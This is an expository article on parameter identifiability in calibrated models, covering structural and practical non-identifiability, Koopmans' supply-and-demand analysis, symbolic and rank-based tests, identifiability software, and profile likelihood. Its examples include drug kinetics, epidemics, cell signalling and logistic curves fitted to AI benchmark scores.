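# Identifiability of model parameters when calibrating to a single observed metric

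## What it means for data to determine a model's parameters

A mathematical model describes part of the world with equations. These contain constants, called parameters, whose values the modeller usually does not know beforehand. Calibration means choosing those values so that the model's output matches an observed metric, such as weekly hospital admissions in an epidemic model or an AI system's score on a test. A parameter is identifiable if only one value of it is compatible with the model's output. If many values are, calibration still returns a number, and the model may still reproduce the data perfectly, but someone else could calibrate the same model to the same data and get a different number with an equally good fit.

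### A straight line, and two ways to lose its slope

The line y = a + bx has two parameters, the intercept a and the slope b. If measurements at x = 1, 2 and 3 give y = 3, 5 and 7, only a = 1 and b = 2 put the line through all three points.

Real measurements carry error, so usually no line goes through every point, and the modeller needs a score for how close a line comes. The common choice is a weighted sum of squares, which Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021) use for models in systems biology in *On structural and practical identifiability*. To compute it, the modeller divides the gap between each observed value and the model's value by the size of the measurement error, squares the results, and adds them up. A small sum means a good fit. Another score is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under given parameter values, read as a function of those values. If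 the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution of known width, the parameter values with the smallest sum of squares also have the highest likelihood.

If every measurement is taken at x = 2, the data determine only the height of the line there, a + 2b = 5, no matter how many measurements there are. A flat line with a = 5 and b = 0 fits as well as a = 1 and b = 2. A second problem arises, even with the three original points, if the modeller treats the slope as the product of two separate effects, so that the model is y = a + bcx. The points fix the product bc at 2, but b = 1 and c = 2 fit exactly as well as b = 4 and c = 0.5. Measuring at other values of x solves the first problem but not the second, because b and c affect the output only through their product.

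Quantities like a + 2b and bc are identifiable combinations, which are functions of several parameters that the data determine even though they don't determine each parameter separately. Knowing the combination is enough for some predictions. In the second example, a and bc are enough to predict y at x = 10. They are not enough to predict the effect of an intervention that raises b by one unit, because the slope would become 4 if b was 1 and c was 2, but 2.5 if b was 4 and c was 0.5.

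### The definition

In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) describes a parameter as identified, roughly, if knowing the whole population behind the data would tell us its value. This requires different values of the parameter to imply different probability distributions of the observable data. The definition refers to distributions because noise makes the same parameter value produce somewhat different data each time. Two parameter values that imply the same distribution are observationally equivalent, and no statistical method can choose between them.

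That definition implicitly assumes unlimited data. Koopmans made this assumption deliberately in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), which set out the idea for economists. Inference goes first from the observations to their probability distribution, then from that distribution to the parameters. A finite sample causes problems only in the first step. Koopmans assumed the distribution was known exactly to see what could still go wrong in the second.

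Failures of the second step are now called structural non-identifiability. Different parameter values give exactly the same output, so more of the same data cannot separate them. The product bc is an example. Bellman and Åström introduced structural identifiability in *On Structural Identifiability* (1970), while asking how far measurements of a system's inputs and outputs can reveal its internal couplings.

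A parameter is practically non-identifiable when perfect data would determine it but the available data leave its confidence interval, the range of values they do not rule out at a chosen level, unbounded on at least one side. Suppose a substance decays as y = A·exp(−kt), where A is the starting amount, t is time and k is the rate of decay. Let A be 100, let the measurement error have a standard deviation of 1, and let the only reading, at t = 1, be 0.3. An exact reading would determine k. This one is consistent with either a small remainder or none, so it excludes slow decay but leaves every k above about 3.8 acceptable at the 95% level, with no upper limit. Wieland and colleagues note that many authors had used "practical identifiability" loosely, mainly to refer to the width of the intervals. Their own criterion requires the intervals of all estimated parameters to be finite. This is stricter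 in one way but laxer in another, because a finite interval can still be too wide to be useful.

A parameter can also be restricted to a range of values without being determined exactly. In the model with bc = 2, suppose we know from another source that c lies between 0.5 and 1. Then b lies between 2 and 4, and more data on y cannot narrow that range. Economists call b set identified, and the range from 2 to 4 its identified set. Lewbel treats point identification as the special case in which the set contains a single value.

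Identifiability can also depend on the parameters' true values. If the starting amount A is zero, the decay curve is zero at every time and k could have any value. Such exceptions are often so few that modellers ignore them, but real data will also constrain k only weakly when A is nonzero but small compared with the noise.

### One number, one series, several metrics

"Calibrated to a single metric" can mean two quite different things, and the decay curve shows how much hangs on which.

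If the metric is one number, calibration yields at most one equation. Suppose the model is A·exp(−kt), with A and k both unknown, and the metric is exactly 50 at t = 1. Then A·exp(−k) = 50. The solutions include A = 100 with k ≈ 0.69, A = 200 with k ≈ 1.39, and A = 50 with no decay, and together they form a curve in the plane of A and k. A modeller who reports one point on that curve has chosen it, deliberately or not, based on something other than the reading.

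If the metric is a series over time, each reading adds an equation, so a single metric can determine more than one parameter. Here, a second exact reading of 25 at t = 2 determines both A and k. Dividing the first reading by the second removes A and leaves exp(k) = 2, so k ≈ 0.69, and substituting back gives A = 100. For exact readings at any two distinct times, k = ln(y₁/y₂)/(t₂ − t₁) and A = y₁·exp(kt₁).

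Even a long series of measurements may not determine every parameter. Suppose a drug leaves the body by two routes, with rates k₁ and k₂. The amount left in the body falls as A·exp(−(k₁ + k₂)t), so a thousand perfect readings of it determine the sum of the rates but not either rate alone. Also measuring the fraction of the drug that eventually leaves by the first route, k₁/(k₁ + k₂), separates the two rates.

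A second metric helps because it depends on the parameters in a different way from the first, not merely because it adds data. Koopmans worked through a dispute on this point. In a simple model of the economy, one equation explains savings by this year's and last year's income, and another explains investment by the same two incomes. Savings equal investment by definition, so the two equations relate the same quantities and nothing in the data distinguishes them. Mordecai Ezekiel proposed splitting investment into four kinds: plant and equipment, housing, short-term items such as inventories, and the net contribution of foreign trade and government. Koopmans found that the split made the equations identifiable, but only because Ezekiel had also included influences specific to one kind, such as a building cycle in housing. If all four kinds had depended only on the same two incomes, measuring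 them separately would not have made the equations identifiable.

### Supply and demand

The study of identifiability grew out of a failure to work out a demand curve from market data. A demand curve gives the quantity buyers want at each price, and a supply curve gives the quantity sellers offer. Market data contain only the point where the two curves cross.

In 1914 the economist Henry Moore plotted yearly changes in the price of pig iron against changes in quantity and claimed to have found a new kind of demand curve, one that sloped upwards. Philip Wright, reviewing the book in 1915, thought that Moore had drawn a supply curve. Demand for pig iron changes with business conditions, and these changes move the intersection of supply and demand along the supply curve. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) describes Wright's objection that if manufacturers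 doubled or quadrupled their output expecting prices to rise in proportion, they would stop trusting Moore's predictions. Stock and Trebbi (2003), in *Who Invented IV Regression?*, point to an earlier explanation in French by Lenoir, from 1913, which other early writers on the problem did not cite. The influential exposition was Working's (1927) *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?*, which argued that whether a fitted curve approximates demand or supply depends on which of the two varies more.

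Koopmans turned the argument into algebra. Let demand be q = D − p and supply be q = S + p, where q is quantity, p is price, and D and S shift from year to year in ways that nobody observes. Adding two thirds of the first equation to one third of the second gives q = (2D + S)/3 − p/3. This equation slopes downwards, as a demand curve should, and holds for every price and quantity the market will produce, but its slope is a third of the true one. Similarly, two fifths of the first equation plus three fifths of the second gives an equally plausible false supply curve, with a fifth of the true slope. More years of prices and quantities cannot distinguish these false curves from the true ones.

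Rainfall data can determine the demand curve. Suppose that rain affects the harvest, and so supply, but has no direct effect on what buyers want. Any mixture of the supply and demand equations then contains rainfall, which the model excludes from the demand equation, so the mixture can't be mistaken for demand. If a wet season lowers the price by 2 and raises the quantity by 2, demand has a slope of −1. The supply curve stays undetermined, and so does the demand curve if rain doesn't affect supply. Wright had published this method in 1928, in an appendix to a book on tariffs.

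A forecaster can predict from the fitted relationship between price and quantity without knowing the separate parameters behind it, as long as those parameters stay the same between the observation and forecast periods. Once a policy or outside event changes one of them, the forecaster has to know what its value was before the change. Koopmans made this argument in economics, but it applies far outside that field.

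### What a good fit leaves open

All the false curves above fit perfectly. Goodness of fit measures how close the best parameter values come to the data, while identifiability concerns how many other values come equally close. The error can be tiny whether many other values fit equally well or none do.

Sometimes a different mechanism fits the data equally well. The encyclopedia article *Statistical Identifiability* describes how the idea of "accident proneness" arose. Accident counts roughly followed a negative binomial distribution, and investigators wrongly assumed that only differences in people's accident rates could produce it. The same distribution can arise if people start out alike and each becomes more likely to have another accident after the first.

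Overfitting is a separate problem. A model overfits when it follows the noise in its data and then predicts new data badly. The line y = a + bcx makes the same predictions as an ordinary straight line, so it need not overfit, and testing it on new data from the same source will not show that b and c are undetermined. A polynomial of degree nine through ten noisy points has exactly one set of coefficients, but it may overfit badly. Wieland and colleagues describe how modellers usually end up with both problems. Their first model fails to match the data, so they add complexity until it does, and by then it has more parameters than the data can support.

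Identifiability also does not show that the model is right. If a straight line is fitted to points from a curve, the data will determine its slope uniquely, and perhaps very precisely, although the curve has no single slope. Any claim that a parameter is identifiable assumes that the model holds, and may depend mostly on the model's assumptions. In *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) considered a line relating two quantities that are both measured with normally distributed error. Unlimited data determine its slope exactly if the true values of the first quantity have a lopsided distribution, but not if they are normally distributed.

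Koopmans and Reiersol insisted that a model should rest on prior knowledge of the phenomenon, not on the wish to identify whatever interests the researcher. Following that wish can be tempting, because setting c = 1 in the model with the product bc makes b identifiable, with the value 2, without worsening the fit. Koopmans and Reiersol added that when the assumptions are only just sufficient to identify an equation, the data cannot test them. Testing requires assumptions beyond that minimum, which the data could contradict.

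Whether a calibration has determined its parameters therefore needs to be investigated case by case. Algebra can sometimes prove the answer before anyone collects data. Profile likelihoods and comparisons of prior and posterior distributions are numerical ways to check whether the available data determine the parameters. In medicine and epidemiology, undetermined parameters have changed predictions or decisions in some cases and not in others. For artificial intelligence, the evidence is mostly re-analyses of benchmark scores and capability trends, along with risk models based on expert estimates. Trials have since tested some of those estimates.

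## What can be proved before any data are collected

To test a model for structural identifiability, a modeller needs only its equations and a list of the quantities to measure. The modeller writes the output as a function of the parameters, sets the outputs for two sets of parameter values equal at all times and for all inputs an experimenter could apply, and solves for one set in terms of the other. If the two sets must be the same, the parameters are globally identifiable. If finitely many sets give the same output, the parameters are locally identifiable, and ideal data would narrow them down to those sets. If the solutions form a continuum, at least some of the parameters are structurally non-identifiable. A single model can contain parameters of all three kinds.

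### A score on a logistic curve

Suppose a series of AI systems takes the same test, and the score after t years follows s(t) = σ(a(C + gt − D)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. C is the starting capability, g is its growth per year, D is the difficulty of the test, and the slope a determines how sharply the score responds to the gap between capability and difficulty.

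Call a second set of values a\*, C\*, g\* and D\*. Since σ always increases, the two scores are equal only if the expressions inside it are equal:

a(C − D) + agt = a\*(C\* − D\*) + a\*g\*t

Both sides are straight lines in t, so they agree at every time only if they have the same intercept and slope, which means a(C − D) = a\*(C\* − D\*) and ag = a\*g\*. These two equations leave two of the four unknowns free. For any positive a\* and any D\*, setting g\* = ag/a\* and C\* = D\* + a(C − D)/a\* gives exactly the same score curve. The scores therefore determine only ag and a(C − D), and none of the four parameters is identifiable, even locally.

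For example, the input to the logistic function is −2 + t when a = 1, C − D = −2 and g = 1, and also when a = 0.5, C − D = −4 and g = 2, because 0.5(−4 + 2t) = −2 + t. In both cases the score is 12% at the start, 50% after two years and 88% after four, but capability grows twice as fast in the second case.

Dividing a(C − D) by ag removes a, so the date at which the score reaches 50%, (D − C)/g, is identifiable. A forecaster who cares only about this test doesn't need to know g. But on a test one unit harder with the same slope, the first set of values gives a score of 50% after three years and the second after two and a half.

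Setting a = 1 and D = 0 makes C and g identifiable by choosing a unit and a zero point for capability. Builders of capability scales anchor their scales with similar conventions, so the value they get for g depends on the unit they choose.

### Hidden quantities and Taylor series

The algebra was short because the score had a formula. Many scientific models are instead differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes and often have no known formula for their solution. The experimenter usually measures only some of the quantities, so the values of the others, called hidden states, are unknown along with the parameters.

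Raue, Karlsson and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of approaches for parameter identifiability analysis of biological systems*, give a small example that still has a formula. A substance x₁ turns into a substance x₂ at rate θ₁, so x₁′ = −θ₁x₁ and x₂′ = θ₁x₁, where the prime marks a rate of change. At the start there is an amount θ₂ of the first substance and none of the second. The instrument measures only x₂, and in arbitrary units, so the reading is y = θ₃x₂ with an unknown conversion factor θ₃. The solution is

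y(t) = θ₂θ₃(1 − exp(−θ₁t))

The rate at which the curve levels off determines θ₁, and the height of its plateau determines only the product θ₂θ₃. For example, ten units read with a factor of 1 give the same curve as five units read with a factor of 2.

In *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, Alsammani (2026) points out that most symbolic methods for harder cases rest on one of two ideas, although their inventors often present the methods as distinct. One idea is to expand the output in a Taylor series, which describes a smooth curve by its value, slope and higher derivatives at a single moment. In the example, y(0) = 0, y′(0) = θ₁θ₂θ₃ and y″(0) = −θ₁²θ₂θ₃. Dividing the second derivative by the first gives −θ₁, and dividing y′(0) by θ₁ then gives θ₂θ₃. Each later derivative is −θ₁ times the one before, so it adds no information.

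In a bigger model, it is much harder to tell how many terms contain enough information, and the expressions grow quickly. *Benchmarking tools for a priori identifiability analysis* (Rey Barreiro and Villaverde, 2023) describes a program, SIAN, that works out this number. SIAN replaces some of the algebra with random trials, so its result is correct with a stated probability.

### Eliminating the hidden states

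The other idea is to combine the equations into an input-output equation, which contains only the measured output, the known inputs and their derivatives. In the example from Raue and colleagues, y′ = θ₁θ₃x₁, and differentiating again gives y″ = −θ₁y′. This equation contains neither of the hidden amounts, nor θ₂ or θ₃. The product θ₂θ₃ appears only in the initial slope y′(0), which is one reason assumptions about starting values matter so much.

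The score curve reduces in the same way. Differentiating it gives s′ = ag·s(1 − s), which contains a and g only as a product. The starting score determines a(C − D).

A standard model of how drugs move through the body shows how elimination can reveal a finite ambiguity. An infusion u(t) enters the blood, x₁. The drug passes into tissue, x₂, at rate a₂₁ and returns at rate a₁₂, and the body eliminates it from the blood at rate a₀₁. Suppose the experimenter measures the drug only in the tissue. The tissue equation gives x₁ = (y′ + a₁₂y)/a₂₁, and substituting this into the blood equation gives

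y″ + (a₀₁ + a₁₂ + a₂₁)y′ + a₀₁a₁₂y = a₂₁u

The coefficient of u determines a₂₁. Once a₂₁ is known, the other two coefficients determine the sum and the product of a₀₁ and a₁₂. Two numbers with a known sum and product are the roots of a quadratic equation, so we learn both values but not which is which. Alsammani simulated a single dose with a₀₁ = 1 and a₁₂ = 2, then with the values exchanged, keeping a₂₁ at 0.5. The two tissue curves differed by at most about 10⁻¹³, which is rounding error. Both rates are locally but not globally identifiable, so a fitting program could return either pair, even though the elimination rate a₀₁ is twice as large in one as in the other.

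Reading parameters off the coefficients can give the wrong answer about identifiability. Suppose x never changes and the experimenter measures y₁ = x and y₂ = θx + θ². The input-output equation, y₂ − θy₁ − θ² = 0, has θ as a coefficient. But if y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 6, then θ² + θ = 6, and θ could be 2 or −3. Determining which is correct requires a second experiment with a different x. Alsammani takes this example from Hong and colleagues, who showed that DAISY, a widely used elimination program, wrongly classifies θ as globally identifiable. A newer package, StructuralIdentifiability.jl, checks for the problem and prints a warning. All but one model in a benchmark collection passed the check, so the problem seems to be rare in practice.

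### Ranks and symmetries

Another approach is to calculate how a tiny change in each parameter affects the output. The sensitivity matrix has a column for each parameter and a row for each measurement at each time, and each entry is the change in the output per unit change in the parameter. If one column is a weighted sum of others, small changes in those other parameters can have the same effect on the output as a small change in this one. The rank of the matrix is the number of columns left after removing such redundant columns one at a time until there are none.

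For the score curve, the columns for C and D are negatives of each other, because raising capability has the same effect as lowering difficulty. The column for a is a weighted sum of the columns for C and g. The four columns therefore have rank two, which matches the two combinations found above.

*On structural and practical identifiability: Current status and update of results* (Heinrich, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2025) explains how to interpret the sensitivity matrix. If the matrix has full rank, the parameters are locally identifiable. A column of zeros means that the parameter has no effect on the output, and linearly dependent columns mean that the parameters can compensate for each other.

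The calculation applies to one set of parameter values, so analysts repeat it at several random sets. It can never establish global identifiability. In the drug model, the matrix has full rank when a₀₁ = 1 and a₁₂ = 2, and also when the values are exchanged, but neither solution can be detected from the other's matrix. A computer that integrates the equations approximately never gets an exact zero, so analysts also have to choose a threshold below which a number counts as zero.

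*Testing structural identifiability by a simple scaling method* (Castro and de Boer, 2020) describes a test meant for biologists to do with pen and paper. The test multiplies every parameter and every hidden state by its own unknown factor and requires each term of the equations to stay the same. A parameter is structurally identifiable if its factor must be 1. If an observed population x dies off as x′ = −λ₁λ₂x, the factors only have to satisfy u₁u₂ = 1, so neither λ₁ nor λ₂ is identifiable. If the population instead follows x′ = λ₁ − λ₂x, with immigration at rate λ₁, both factors must be 1, so both parameters are identifiable.

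This test catches only rescalings. Villaverde and Massonis (2021), in *On testing structural identifiability by a simple scaling method*, applied it to the FitzHugh–Nagumo model of a nerve cell, in which the experimenter measures x₁ but not x₂:

x₁′ = c(x₁ − x₁³/3 − x₂ + d)

x₂′ = (x₁ + a − bx₂)/c

Every factor is 1, so the test passes all four parameters. But if we add any number ε to both x₂ and d, and bε to a, the additions cancel in both equations and x₁ behaves as before, so a and d are non-identifiable. The score curve has a similar symmetry, since adding the same amount to C and D leaves it unchanged.

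Castro and de Boer (2021), in *The limitations, dangers, and benefits of simple methods for testing identifiability*, accept the criticism that passing their test is necessary for identifiability but not sufficient. They still defend it as a check that takes minutes and needs little mathematics. That seems fair as long as modellers use it only to find non-identifiable parameters. If every parameter passes, modellers need another method to establish identifiability.

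### Three methods on the same model

Raue and colleagues compared three independently developed approaches on a published model of how cells respond to the signalling protein interleukin-13. The model has 14 state variables, eight measured outputs and 23 unknown parameters. DAISY eliminates the hidden states. Exact Arithmetic Rank computes the rank of a matrix like the one above, but with whole numbers, so it needs no threshold for deciding which values count as zero. Profile likelihood fits the model to real or simulated data, then fixes one parameter at a series of values and refits all the others each time. If the fit never gets worse, the fixed parameter is structurally non-identifiable.

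| Approach | What it can establish | Time on this model | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAISY | Global and local identifiability | About 120 minutes | Needs polynomials or ratios of polynomials; can run out of memory |
| Exact Arithmetic Rank | Local identifiability | About 30 seconds | Needs polynomials or ratios of polynomials |
| Profile likelihood | Structural and practical identifiability within the range it covers | About 30 minutes | Needs real or simulated data; refitting can stop at a fit that is not the best |

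All three found the same five structurally non-identifiable parameters. As in the small example, this was because the experimenters had measured two kinds of messenger RNA, the molecules that carry instructions for making proteins, only in arbitrary units, so a larger amount with a smaller conversion factor would give the same readings. Fixing the two conversion factors would make the whole model globally identifiable.

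Three methods that work so differently are unlikely to be wrong about the same five parameters. The evidence that the other 18 have unique values is weaker, because only DAISY could have found a second, separate solution, and the researchers ran it on a version of the model they had simplified by hand to ten equations. Profile likelihood also showed that six of those 18 had no finite confidence interval given the actual data.

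### How the measurement plan changes the answer

Identifiability depends on both the model and the plan for measuring it. In the drug model, measuring the drug in the tissue with a known infusion leaves two possible solutions. If there is no infusion and the starting amounts are unknown, none of the three rates is identifiable. If the experimenter instead measures the drug in the blood and knows the infusion up to a constant factor, all three rates and that factor are globally identifiable.

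Alsammani shows that a second tissue experiment resolves the ambiguity if an added substance slows elimination without changing the exchange with the tissue. Each experiment gives the sum and product of a₁₂ and its own elimination rate, so these two rates are the roots of a quadratic equation. The equations from the two experiments share only one root, a₁₂. Repeating the original experiment doesn't help, because each repetition has the same ambiguity.

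Whether an epidemic model's parameters are identifiable can depend on which metric is observed. In the simplest model, people move from susceptible to infectious to recovered, and a complete curve of new infections determines both the transmission rate and the recovery rate. Alsammani also analyses a model with an incubation stage and a hospital, observed only through hospital admissions. None of its five parameters is globally identifiable, and only the rate at which exposed people become infectious is locally identifiable. The discharge rate has no effect on admissions. The other three parameters cannot be determined because a large, mild epidemic can produce the same admissions as a small, severe one. For example, doubling the numbers of susceptible, exposed and infectious people leaves admissions unchanged if the transmission rate and the rate at which infectious people enter hospital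 both halve, and the recovery rate rises enough to keep the total rate of leaving the infectious group constant.

Adding the curve of new infections determines the size of the epidemic but leaves an ambiguity between the rate of becoming infectious and the total rate of leaving the infectious group, like the one in the drug model. Clinical data on the incubation period resolve this ambiguity, and the number of people in hospital gives the discharge rate.

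Knowing a variable's starting value can identify as many parameters as measuring it over time. In a common model of viral infection, the amount of virus in the blood determines only the product of the rate at which the body makes new target cells and the rate at which infected cells release virus. Counting the target cells once, before treatment, separates these two rates, as does counting them continuously. Neither count shows which of two other rates is the clearance of virus and which is the death of infected cells, but knowing which process is faster is enough to assign them. Alsammani cites estimates for HIV of about 0.3 days for the average life of a virus particle and 2.2 days for a productively infected cell. Such an ordering can rule out one of two separate solutions, but it only narrows the range when the solutions form a continuum.

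### Software and common mistakes

Programs now do most of this algebra. Alsammani's tutorial uses StructuralIdentifiability.jl, a free package for the Julia programming language. Given the equations and measured outputs, the package first runs a rank test for local identifiability, then tests for global identifiability by elimination. It can also return the identifiable combinations. On six small models, the rank test took less than 0.02 seconds and the global test less than 0.2 seconds.

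Such times are a poor guide to how long larger models will take. In an older benchmark of the package's algorithm, a model with four states took about 400 seconds, one with twelve took about 40 seconds, and one with fifteen hadn't finished after five hours. Most of the 13 programs that Rey Barreiro and Villaverde examined also require equations that contain only polynomials and ratios of polynomials.

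Heinrich and colleagues argue that structural analysis is no longer a bottleneck. They tested StrucID, a program that computes the rank of the sensitivity matrix numerically, on 16 models. They found it fast, with no wrong results, even on two models that contained functions other than polynomials and their ratios. However, StrucID tests only local identifiability, and one of the co-authors is a developer of the program. Other groups have had mixed results with other software. *Identifiability investigation of within-host models of acute virus infection* (2024) compared three programs on four models. The programs agreed on three models, but one program returned no result for the fourth, which had unknown starting values. *Practical indistinguishability in a gene regulatory network inference problem, a case study* (2025) screened a large family of gene-network models and showed that thousands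 were identifiable, but the analysis of many highly non-linear ones had not finished after 24 hours on a computing cluster.

A modeller can often rewrite a function that these programs don't accept. The logistic function is not a ratio of polynomials, but the equation s′ = ag·s(1 − s) contains only polynomials and describes the same score curve. The choice of new variable can change the result, as Alsammani shows with the growth model C′ = rC^α, where C is the number of cases so far and the experimenter observes new cases, C′. If the modeller introduces x = rC^α, the package finds α identifiable, and r follows from it. If the modeller introduces w = C^α instead, the package classifies r as non-identifiable. The second version omits the condition that w must start at C(0)^α, so a change in w can offset a change in r, which the original model does not allow.

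Several of the common mistakes that Alsammani lists come from trusting the fit. Modellers estimate parameters before checking identifiability and assume that the optimiser has found the only solution. They blame the software for a problem in the equations and the measurement plan. They also don't say whether they knew, estimated or assumed the starting values, and they don't repeat the analysis after changing the model or its outputs. Another mistake is to copy an identifiability result from a textbook. Many textbooks include the drug model, but the result depends on whether the experimenter measures blood or tissue.

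When the analysis finds non-identifiable parameters, Alsammani recommends estimating and reporting the identifiable combinations instead. The simplest repair is often to fix one parameter at a chosen value, but Wieland and colleagues note that this usually loses information about the scale of some component. They describe a semi-automatic procedure that found two groups of non-identifiable parameters in a 75-parameter model and rewrote the model within minutes. The modeller still had to choose the new parameters, and it can be hard to find ones with a biological meaning.

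### Dependence on the assumed model

All these proofs assume that the model is correct and that the modeller knows its output exactly at every moment. Noise and a limited number of readings can therefore leave a provably identifiable parameter undetermined.

The assumption that the model is correct matters just as much. Suppose capability in the score example grows exponentially instead of linearly, so that s(t) = σ(a(C·exp(gt) − D)). The expression inside the logistic function is now aC·exp(gt) − aD. Unless g or aC is zero, two such expressions agree at all times only if they have the same g, the same aC and the same aD. The growth rate g, which was non-identifiable before, is now globally identifiable, even though the test and the list of measurements haven't changed and the slope a is still unknown. This result comes entirely from assuming exponential growth, which the algebra can't justify.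 Over a few years of slow growth an exponential is almost a straight line, so the scores might not provide much evidence for the assumption either.

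## Finding undetermined parameters with profile likelihood

Unlike algebra, profile likelihood can show whether a particular set of noisy readings is good enough to determine a parameter. The profile is a curve showing the best fit a modeller can reach at each fixed value of that parameter. Statisticians were already using profile likelihood to calculate confidence intervals when *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models* (Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, 2009) proposed it as a test for both structural and practical non-identifiability.

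### The algorithm and its threshold

The procedure for one parameter is:

1. Fit all the parameters and record the highest log-likelihood.
2. Move the chosen parameter a small step away from its best value and hold it there.
3. Refit all the others, starting from their previous values, and record the best log-likelihood.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit is clearly worse or the number of steps reaches a limit. Then return to the best fit and go the other way.

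An evenly spaced grid works, but it has more points than needed where the profile is flat and can be too coarse where it is steep. The software that Raue and colleagues published adjusts the step size so that each step worsens the fit by about a tenth of the total loss allowed. It also sets a maximum step size, because no step along a flat profile would worsen the fit that much.

The 95% confidence interval contains every value of the parameter for which twice the drop in log-likelihood is at most 3.84. If the errors are normal and their size is known, twice the drop equals the rise in the weighted sum of squares, which we call the misfit. If we hold the parameter at its true value, twice the drop approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable, so it stays below 3.84 in about 95% of datasets.

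The threshold is exact if the output depends linearly on the parameters and the errors are normally distributed with known variance. Otherwise it is an approximation that improves with more data. Wang and Hao (2026), in *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling*, warn that it may be unreliable when the model has many other parameters relative to the amount of data. The threshold applies to one parameter at a time, so a joint confidence region for several parameters needs a higher one.

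The interval will also be wrong if the assumed error is wrong. Halving the assumed error quadruples the misfit everywhere and may close an interval that should be open. Xu (2025), in *Parameter Identifiability of RNA Dynamics in PDE Transport Models*, estimated the error from the gap between two simulated curves, one using the fitted parameter values and the other using rounded ones. That gap doesn't measure the scatter in the experimental readings, so Xu's intervals may not have the stated 95% confidence.

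### Three shapes

When the misfit is plotted against the value of an identifiable parameter, it rises above the threshold on both sides of its minimum. The two points where it crosses the threshold are the ends of a finite interval, which need not be symmetric.

A structurally non-identifiable parameter has a completely flat profile, because the other parameters can compensate for any change in it.

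The profile of a practically non-identifiable parameter has a single lowest point, but on one or both sides it never reaches the threshold. A fitting program will return the value at the lowest point, which doesn't show that the interval is open. The classification depends on the confidence level. If the misfit levels off at 3, the interval is open at the 95% level but closed at the 68% level, where the threshold is 1.

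A flat profile suggests structural non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, because a parameter with a very weak effect can also have a flat profile. Xu modelled RNA molecules in frog egg cells, which switch between drifting freely and travelling along the cell's internal tracks. The only observed metric was the brightness of a small spot as it recovered over 200 seconds after a laser bleached it. The speed of travel and the rate of drifting were identifiable in all three regions of the cell, but the two switching rates were not. In each of two regions, one of the switching rates was only practically non-identifiable. In the third, both rates had flat profiles and Xu classified them as structurally non-identifiable, although the model and the metric were the same. The profiles there were probably flat because switching was too rare to detect. The simulated molecules left the tracks at a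 rate of 10⁻⁵, presumably per second, so only about 0.2% of those on the tracks would have left during the recording.

### A ceiling that early data cannot determine

Suppose a quantity grows as y = L/(1 + exp(−(t − m))), where L is the ceiling it approaches and m is the time at which it reaches half of L. Let L = 100 and m = 5. We observe y at t = 0, 1 and 2, with a known error of 10% of the true value, and the three readings happen to lie exactly on the true curve, at about 0.67, 1.80 and 4.74.

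A curve with L = 1000 and m = 7.303 differs from the true curve by less than 5% at all three times, which is less than half the measurement error. At t = 10, however, the true curve gives about 99 and the other about 937.

The ceiling is structurally identifiable. Taking the reciprocal of the growth equation gives

1/y = 1/L + (exp(m)/L)·exp(−t)

which is a straight line in exp(−t) with intercept 1/L, so exact readings at any two times would determine L. But even at t = 2, the latest reading, the term 1/L makes up less than 5% of 1/y, and an error of 10% hides it.

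To calculate the profile, we fix L at a series of values and refit m each time.

| Ceiling L, held fixed | Refitted m | Rise in misfit | Prediction at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 12 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 20 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 0.09 | 50 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 0.08 | 936 |
| No ceiling | – | 0.09 | 14,500 |

The last row is a pure exponential, which the curve becomes as L goes to infinity. Keeping the true curve's early exponential growth but removing the ceiling raises the misfit by about 0.29. Refitting the exponential's starting level reduces this increase to 0.09. Both increases are far below 3.84, so the 95% interval for L runs from about 12 to infinity.

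Excluding the exponential would require repeating the same three readings about 41 times, with their averages still on the true curve. A single extra reading at t = 4, when y is 27% of its ceiling, would also exclude it by raising its misfit to about 7.

In epidemic models, the final size of an outbreak is hard to determine from early data. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) simulated an outbreak that levelled off at 20,000 cases and fitted the model to longer and longer stretches of it. The two parameters that control early growth were well determined before the peak, but the final size generally needed data from near the peak or later. Ceilings fitted to trends in AI benchmark scores can have the same problem.

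A forecaster may care less about L than about the prediction. Wieland and colleagues describe a prediction profile likelihood, which fixes a prediction, rather than a parameter, at a chosen value and refits all the parameters under that constraint. For y at t = 10, the 95% interval is between about 12 and 16,000, which is too wide to be useful. It has an upper limit, unlike the interval for L, because no curve in this model grows faster than an exponential.

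An open end also shows that a simpler model fits acceptably. In the example, the data are consistent with an exponential, which has one fewer parameter. Wieland and colleagues recommend simplifying the model in such cases if collecting more data isn't feasible. Simplifying makes the remaining parameters identifiable, but it doesn't make the long-range forecast more reliable. A modeller who drops the ceiling here will predict 14,500 at t = 10, with a fairly narrow interval, when the true value is 99.

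### Reading trade-offs from the refitted parameters

As the modeller changes one parameter, the refitted values of the others show how they compensate. In the table above, increasing L from 100 to 1,000 raises m by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. This keeps L·exp(−m), the starting level of the early exponential growth, nearly constant. The early data determine this combination well.

Raue and colleagues used such plots on a model of the JAK-STAT signalling pathway, through which the hormone erythropoietin activates a protein called STAT. The activated erythropoietin receptor attaches phosphate to STAT outside the nucleus at rate p₁. The phosphorylated molecules pair up at rate p₂, and the pairs enter the nucleus at rate p₃. The pairs separate there, and the molecules leave the nucleus after a delay set by p₄. The experimenters measured phosphorylated STAT and total STAT outside the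 nucleus, both in arbitrary units. The model had seven unknowns: the four rates, the starting amount of STAT, and a conversion factor for each measurement.

The profiles of p₂, the starting amount and both conversion factors were flat. When Raue and colleagues increased the starting amount, the refitted values of the other three fell so that the product of each with the starting amount stayed constant. The rates p₁, p₃ and p₄ did not change. The data contained no information about absolute concentrations, and measuring any one of the four quantities would make all of them structurally identifiable.

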